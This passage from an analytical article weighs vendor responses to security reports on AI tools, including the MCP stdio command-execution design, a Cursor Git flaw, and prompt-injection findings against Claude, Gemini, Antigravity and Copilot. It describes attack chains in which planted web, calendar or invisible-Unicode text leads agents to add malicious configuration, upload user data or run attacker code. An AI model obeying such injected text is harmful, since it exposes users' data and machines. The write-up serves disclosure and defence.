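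The largest of these disputes concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, Anthropic still maintains the official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that other developers build on.

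### Starting a program from a setting

An AI application reaches each tool through a small program called an MCP server, which often runs on the user's own computer. In this local mode, called stdio (for "standard input/output"), the application starts the server and exchanges messages with it through the text channels that the operating system gives every program.

The application's configuration names the program to start and any arguments to pass to it. A developer might enter "python" and the name of a script. The SDK passes both values to the operating system, which normally runs the program with the application's permissions. The SDK does not first check that the program is an MCP server. If the program fails to respond like one, the SDK reports an error, but by then the program has already run.

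This is harmless when the developer chooses the values, but OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes applications that let other people supply them. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, let anyone who could open its settings page add a server without logging in. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers in its interface but still accepted requests for local ones. Windsurf, an AI code editor, kept the settings in a file that its AI could change. Hidden instructions on a web page could make the AI add a malicious entry, which then ran without the user's approval.

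OX contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026, and asked it to change the SDKs, a change that would have protected every application built on them. Anthropic answered that the behaviour was "expected". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes a longer reply, in which Anthropic says it believes the design "does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* says that this account of Anthropic's position comes from OX, and that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has said on the record. Anthropic did not reply to VentureBeat's request for comment.

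Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic changed its security notice to recommend caution with stdio adapters. OX's researchers said the change "didn't fix anything". Carter Rees, an AI executive whom VentureBeat interviewed, agreed with OX about the design but called the updated notice "a meaningful step".

According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX told Anthropic that it planned to publish, and Anthropic raised no objection. This was consistent with Anthropic's view that there was nothing to fix. OX published on April 15, after more than 30 separate disclosures to the makers of affected products.

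### How many systems were exposed?

The two large numbers in OX's headline are much less certain than its tests. According to flyingpenguin, OX found 7,374 public servers using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The figure of 200,000 is an extrapolation, about 27 times as large. The smaller count is also uncertain because VentureBeat describes these as servers on public addresses with stdio active, and a server can use stdio without letting strangers choose what it starts.

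The figure of 150 million downloads is an even weaker measure of exposure. flyingpenguin attributes 73 million downloads to Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM (which connects applications to different AI models), and 22 million to FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. These add up to 152 million, so the headline figure is probably their sum. It would then count some installations twice, because FastMCP is built on Anthropic's SDK. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly. Most developers who install the SDK presumably write the start command themselves.

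OX's demonstrations are better evidence. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, which shows that professional developers had made this mistake. They also counted 915 public copies of LangFlow, the clearest group at risk because they required no login, although LangFlow was meant for local use.

OX also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP registries, the directories where people find servers to install, and nine accepted it. This is a worrying but separate problem, because a malicious server harms whoever installs it, however safely the application starts it.

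### Who should check the command?

Anthropic's best argument is that stdio exists to start local programs. Whoever controls the configuration is supposed to be able to run programs on that machine, so choosing one gives them no new power. An application that lets a stranger fill in the configuration gives the stranger that power, and its developer is the one who can take it away. The SDK receives only text, which does not show whether the developer or a visitor wrote it.

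A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article, who develops agent software, added that restricting the command would not stop a malicious plugin, because the attacker controls both the command and the program it starts and could move the harmful code into the program. The protocol's maintainers argue similarly in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, writing that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that stdio "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not limit what a program can reach. However, the policy mostly concerns attacks between a client and a server, while OX's more serious cases involve an outsider who controls neither.

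flyingpenguin quotes similar answers from other vendors. LangChain, whose framework passes the command through to Anthropic's code, said that checking untrusted input was "the responsibility of the application author". FastMCP said that stdio starts a program "by design, per the MCP specification". Google, asked about its Gemini CLI coding assistant, said the issue was known and that it planned no fix in the near term. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said the editor's behaviour was by design because the user must click to accept a change to the settings file.

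According to flyingpenguin, who promotes his own security tool, five organisations giving the same answer is a sign of shallow thinking about threats. But Cursor's answer differs in an important way from those of Anthropic, LangChain and FastMCP. Those three make components and can reasonably leave the checking to the developers of applications. Cursor is one of those developers, and it left the checking to the user.

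OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* notes that users may approve an AI's edit to a settings file without knowing what it contains. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* sets a higher standard for applications that install local servers with one click. They must show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. An AI editing a settings file is not quite the same as a one-click installation, but the reason for the rule applies just as well, because a click can work as a boundary only if people can see what they are agreeing to.

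Some vendors relied on a sandbox instead. OX Security accepts that a sandbox keeps an attacker away from other users' data, but notes that the attacker could still use the vendor's computers to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other attacks. Those harms fall on the vendor, which can fairly decide to accept them.

#### OX's proposals

OX's best evidence against leaving the job to developers is Flowise, another tool for building AI applications. Flowise filtered the commands by allowing only a few well-known programs, but OX got around the filter because one of those programs can run other commands. Developers who have never heard of the danger are unlikely to do better than one who knew about it and tried to prevent it.

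But Flowise's failure also weakens OX's case. OX proposed, among other things, that Anthropic build a list of permitted or blocked commands into the SDKs. The same difficulty would then affect every developer using the SDKs, and developers might trust the list more than they should.

OX also suggested that applications let users choose only from commands the developer had set up in advance. This would work, and developers can already do it without changing the SDKs. Another proposal was a setting with "unsafe" in its name that developers would have to switch on before the SDK would run arbitrary commands. Since the SDK can't determine where a command came from, every developer might have to switch the setting on. Many would copy it without thinking, as they do with other unsafe options, but reviewers could at least search for it.

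Anthropic seems to have been right that the flaw was in the applications, but its case for changing nothing in the SDKs is weaker. Besides its own findings, OX Security lists five related CVE records from other researchers' reports in 2025 and 2026. When that many independent teams make the same mistake, the designer can expect others to make it too, much as Anyscale could with Ray's missing login. OX also has an interest in the dispute, since it sells a product that now flags this pattern in customers' code, but the repeated mistakes are real regardless of that interest.

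MCP got a major revision on July 28, 2026, and the main change was that the protocol no longer keeps track of sessions, according to SecurityWeek. The maintainers' guidance still describes a malicious start command as one of the main attacks on local servers, so the basic behaviour appears to be unchanged. However, their security group lists the isolation of stdio programs as a topic it shares with the group in charge of connections, according to Model Context Protocol.

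### One identifier or many

The CVE rules contain a test for almost exactly this dispute. Rule 4.2.14 covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another product. It requires a separate identifier for each implementation known to be vulnerable if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and a single identifier if there is not. A CNA that is uncertain should assign separate identifiers. The rule predates OX's report, since Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes the same wording from an earlier edition.

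Stdio can be used securely if a developer writes the command into the program and lets nobody else change it. OX Security's own technical article presents this as the intended use. LiteLLM's developers also fixed their product even though Anthropic did not change the SDK. The rule therefore calls for many identifiers, which is largely what happened. OX's advisory lists CVE records for 12 products, including LiteLLM, Flowise and Windsurf, and none for the SDK.

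OX could respond by citing rule 4.2.13, which requires a single identifier for products that are vulnerable because they share the same vulnerable code. All these products use SDK code to start programs, but OX would still have to prove that this code is itself vulnerable. The code does what a careful developer wants, and it is safe in some applications and dangerous in others.

Separate records are also more useful to customers in this case. A company that runs LiteLLM can see which version is safe. A single record for the protocol might have stayed open indefinitely and caused scanners to flag every product that uses MCP, including the safe ones. But each separate record depends on somebody finding the mistake in that product and requesting an identifier. LangFlow, which had hundreds of copies on the open internet, was still marked "Unassigned" in OX's advisory, although the rule requires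 an identifier for every known vulnerable implementation. Its maintainers received OX's report on January 11 but, by OX's account, did not acknowledge it directly until March 18.

The rule decides how to count vulnerabilities, and a vendor can win a dispute over the count and still have a design that invites mistakes. Smimite's reaction to OX's report seems about right. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, he called the report worth reading but its technical finding narrower than the headline suggests, and he responded by auditing his own company's MCP server.

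### Opening a folder in Cursor

When Cursor defended its handling of the MCP settings file, it relied on the user's click. In another dispute, there was nothing to click.

On December 15, 2025, the AI security company Mindgard found that Cursor on Windows looked for Git, the program that tracks changes to code, in several places, including the folder the user had just opened. If that folder contained a malicious program with Git's file name, Cursor ran it. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* reports that Cursor did this without any prompt and kept running the program while the project was open. The flaw did not involve AI models or prompt injection.

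Mindgard reported the flaw the same day to Cursor's published address for security reports, and got no confirmation. Cursor's security chief later explained that an automated step had failed, and invited Mindgard to resubmit the report through HackerOne. HackerOne closed it as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the behaviour and passed the details to Cursor. By Mindgard's account, Cursor then stopped answering. Mindgard published on July 14, 2026, when it believed the flaw was still there.

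Cursor defended its decision in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) by appealing to "a shared responsibility model". It argued that customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to bring into Cursor, and that reports that depend on malicious material already being there generally fall outside its bug bounty. It added that the attack needed Windows and a file with exactly the right name, and that customers who work with untrusted projects could turn on Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor in effect apologised for not telling Mindgard its decision promptly.

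Mindgard's reply, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, makes two good points. First, Workspace Trust is off by default, and its restricted mode disables the AI features that people use Cursor for. Second, developers open unfamiliar projects to find out whether they can trust them, but Cursor's reasoning would require them to decide before looking. The before-and-after test also supports Mindgard's position, because a file in a downloaded folder can do nothing until something runs it, and Cursor ran it.

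The fix for this kind of flaw was also well established. Mindgard names several Git tools whose makers had fixed the same problem by making the tools look for Git only in trusted places. The flaw was an ordinary mistake in how one program finds another, and fixing it didn't require a new boundary for AI products. Cursor nevertheless responded with an argument about what people feed to an AI agent.

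Cursor had provided an optional setting before the dispute, but customers would not learn from it that opening a folder may run whatever is inside. Cursor's statement also doesn't mention any earlier publication of the shared responsibility model.

The security company VulnCheck, apparently not Cursor, soon produced a CVE record for the flaw. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) credits Mindgard and lists a score of 8.8, in which opening the project counts as user interaction. The description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) says the program runs "without any user interaction", which is true only once the project is open.

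In August Cursor added to its statement that it had changed the behaviour. The editor now locates Git on its own and refuses any copy in the open folder, and Cursor told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor may have acted earlier, although its original statement mentioned no repair. A customer wrote in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that press reports quoted a Cursor spokesperson as saying the issue was "addressed on July 13, 2026", the day before Mindgard published. The customer's own tests also suggested that the attack no longer worked.

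The customer's security team had meanwhile stopped staff from using Cursor because the team had no vendor statement to check, so Cursor's refusal to treat the report as a vulnerability hurt Cursor too. Cursor could have answered the team's question with a short advisory naming the fixed version, without conceding anything about its bounty.

### Two reports about Claude

Anthropic changed its mind much faster about a report from Johann Rehberger, a researcher who specialises in attacks on AI assistants. In October 2025 he showed that a prompt injection could make Claude collect a user's data and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude ran code in a sandbox that could connect to only a short list of internet addresses, but the list included Anthropic's own service, which allowed the upload.

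Rehberger's report was closed within about an hour as a model safety matter, outside the scope of the security programme. Several days later, after he had published, Anthropic told him that data theft of this kind was in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake in its process.

The data got out through the network restriction, which is ordinary software. Anthropic could, for instance, have allowed uploads only to the user's own account, without retraining the model. The first label is understandable because the attack starts with text that misleads a model, but a screener is more likely to send such a report to the right team by asking how the data left the system than by asking how the attack began.

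Anthropic had warned users that the feature could expose their data, and had advised them to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. The defence therefore depended partly on users' attention, which is weak protection because an upload can finish in seconds and people use an agent largely so that they don't have to watch every step. Anthropic accepted the report, but in January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that the same route also worked in Claude Cowork, a newly released agent for office tasks.

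In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a report from the security company LayerX about Claude Desktop Extensions, which are packaged MCP servers that people install on their own computers. LayerX found that the extensions run with the user's full permissions and no sandbox. In its demonstration, a calendar entry contained instructions, the user asked Claude in general terms to deal with recent events, and Claude used another extension to run the attacker's code. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

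Anthropic answered that this fell outside its threat model. It argued that users choose which local servers to install and what permissions to give them, so the boundary depends on their choices and their computer's own protections. That answer is fair when a user installs one powerful extension, but it is less convincing here because neither extension posed the same danger by itself. As with Config Connector, the danger came from the combination, since the calendar extension let in text from strangers, the other could run commands, and Claude connected them.

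The main remaining safeguard against the attack was Claude's judgement about whether to follow instructions in a calendar entry. Models are getting better at this, but no developer promises that they will always get it right. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers seem to agree that a firmer safeguard is needed. They currently recommend that applications run local servers in a sandbox with minimal permissions by default. Because they don't require this, an unsandboxed extension does not break the protocol's rules.

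LayerX's score of 10 was also too high, because it suggests that an attacker can reach anyone who uses the product. This attack worked only on users who had a particular combination of extensions and gave Claude a very open-ended request.

### Hidden text in Gemini

Google rejected a September 2025 report from the security company FireTail that an attacker could use invisible characters to hide instructions for Gemini in an email or a calendar invitation. Unicode, the standard that computers use to represent writing, includes some characters that do not appear on the screen but that a language model can still read. The hidden instructions might lead Gemini to give the user a false summary of a meeting or misreport who had organised it.

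Google declined to act because it considered this social engineering, which works by deceiving a person. The argument has some merit when Gemini only displays an answer, because the user still has to believe it and act on it. But Google was relying on the user's judgement, and the attack hid the evidence that a careful user could normally check for signs of deception.

FireTail also reported that the same technique did not work on ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. An application can remove most of these characters before the model reads them, although some have legitimate uses, such as in certain flag emojis. The repair would therefore have been fairly easy and would not have required improving the model's judgement. As with the wrong account number, the flaw matters more if Gemini can act without the user, for instance by sending emails.

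### Antigravity's known issues

Google took a more candid approach with Antigravity, an AI code editor it released in November 2025. It acknowledged in a published list of known issues that a prompt injection could make the agent leak data or run malicious commands, and it warned users about these risks during setup. Researchers who reported the same problems could not expect a reward, because Google already knew about them.

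This is closer to "won't fix yet" than to "working as designed", because Google did not claim that the behaviour was harmless or intended. Such a list saves researchers from writing reports that the vendor will reject and warns customers of a danger before they depend on the product. Of the vendors in these disputes, Google was the clearest in advance about what its agent could not withstand.

However, the flaws Google lists as known issues remain open. Rehberger complained that several of Antigravity's weaknesses came from Windsurf, whose code Google had used to build the editor, and that he had reported them to Windsurf in May 2025. Google had therefore released a new product with flaws reported six months earlier. Problems can also stay on a known-issues list indefinitely, particularly if it has no dates. Google also used the phrase "known issue" when it told OX that it planned no early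 fix for Gemini CLI. If Google stated when it expected to deal with each issue, customers could decide whether to wait.

The warning also does little for a developer who accepts it. Antigravity's settings let users decide how often the agent must ask before it runs a command. Asking every time makes the user's approval the security boundary, but it also makes the agent slow and tiresome to use. Letting the agent decide is more convenient, but it leaves the choice to the same model the attacker is trying to mislead.

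### Copilot's sandbox

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell publicly objected after Microsoft rejected four of his findings about Copilot. He had used prompt injections to reveal its system prompt, bypassed a restriction on uploaded file types by disguising the contents, and run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft said the findings did not meet its published criteria because they crossed no security boundary or affected only the person making the request.

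Microsoft had the stronger case, at least on what Russell had shown. Under its published AI bug bar, extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. Copilot's Linux environment exists to run code, so a user who runs commands there gains little unless those commands can escape it or reach someone else's data. Russell had not shown that he could exceed the tool's permissions, which were the security boundary. Developers should not keep passwords in system prompts anyway, since these prompts leak quite often.

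Russell's finding about file types is harder to dismiss. If Microsoft blocks certain files to protect the system that processes them, a bypass could be a security problem even if the first demonstration does no damage. If it blocks them only because Copilot handles them badly, the bypass is an ordinary bug. Microsoft could have settled this by explaining why it blocks them.

In June 2025, by contrast, Microsoft had published a critical CVE record, CVE-2025-32711, for a prompt injection that let an attacker extract a company's data through Copilot by sending an email, without anyone clicking. The two cases differ in whose data the attacker could reach, a distinction that is fairly clear in Microsoft's rules. Some of Russell's critics nevertheless went too far in calling prompt injection merely a known limitation of language models. The limitation explains why the model follows the wrong instructions,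 but the developer still decides what the model can reach.
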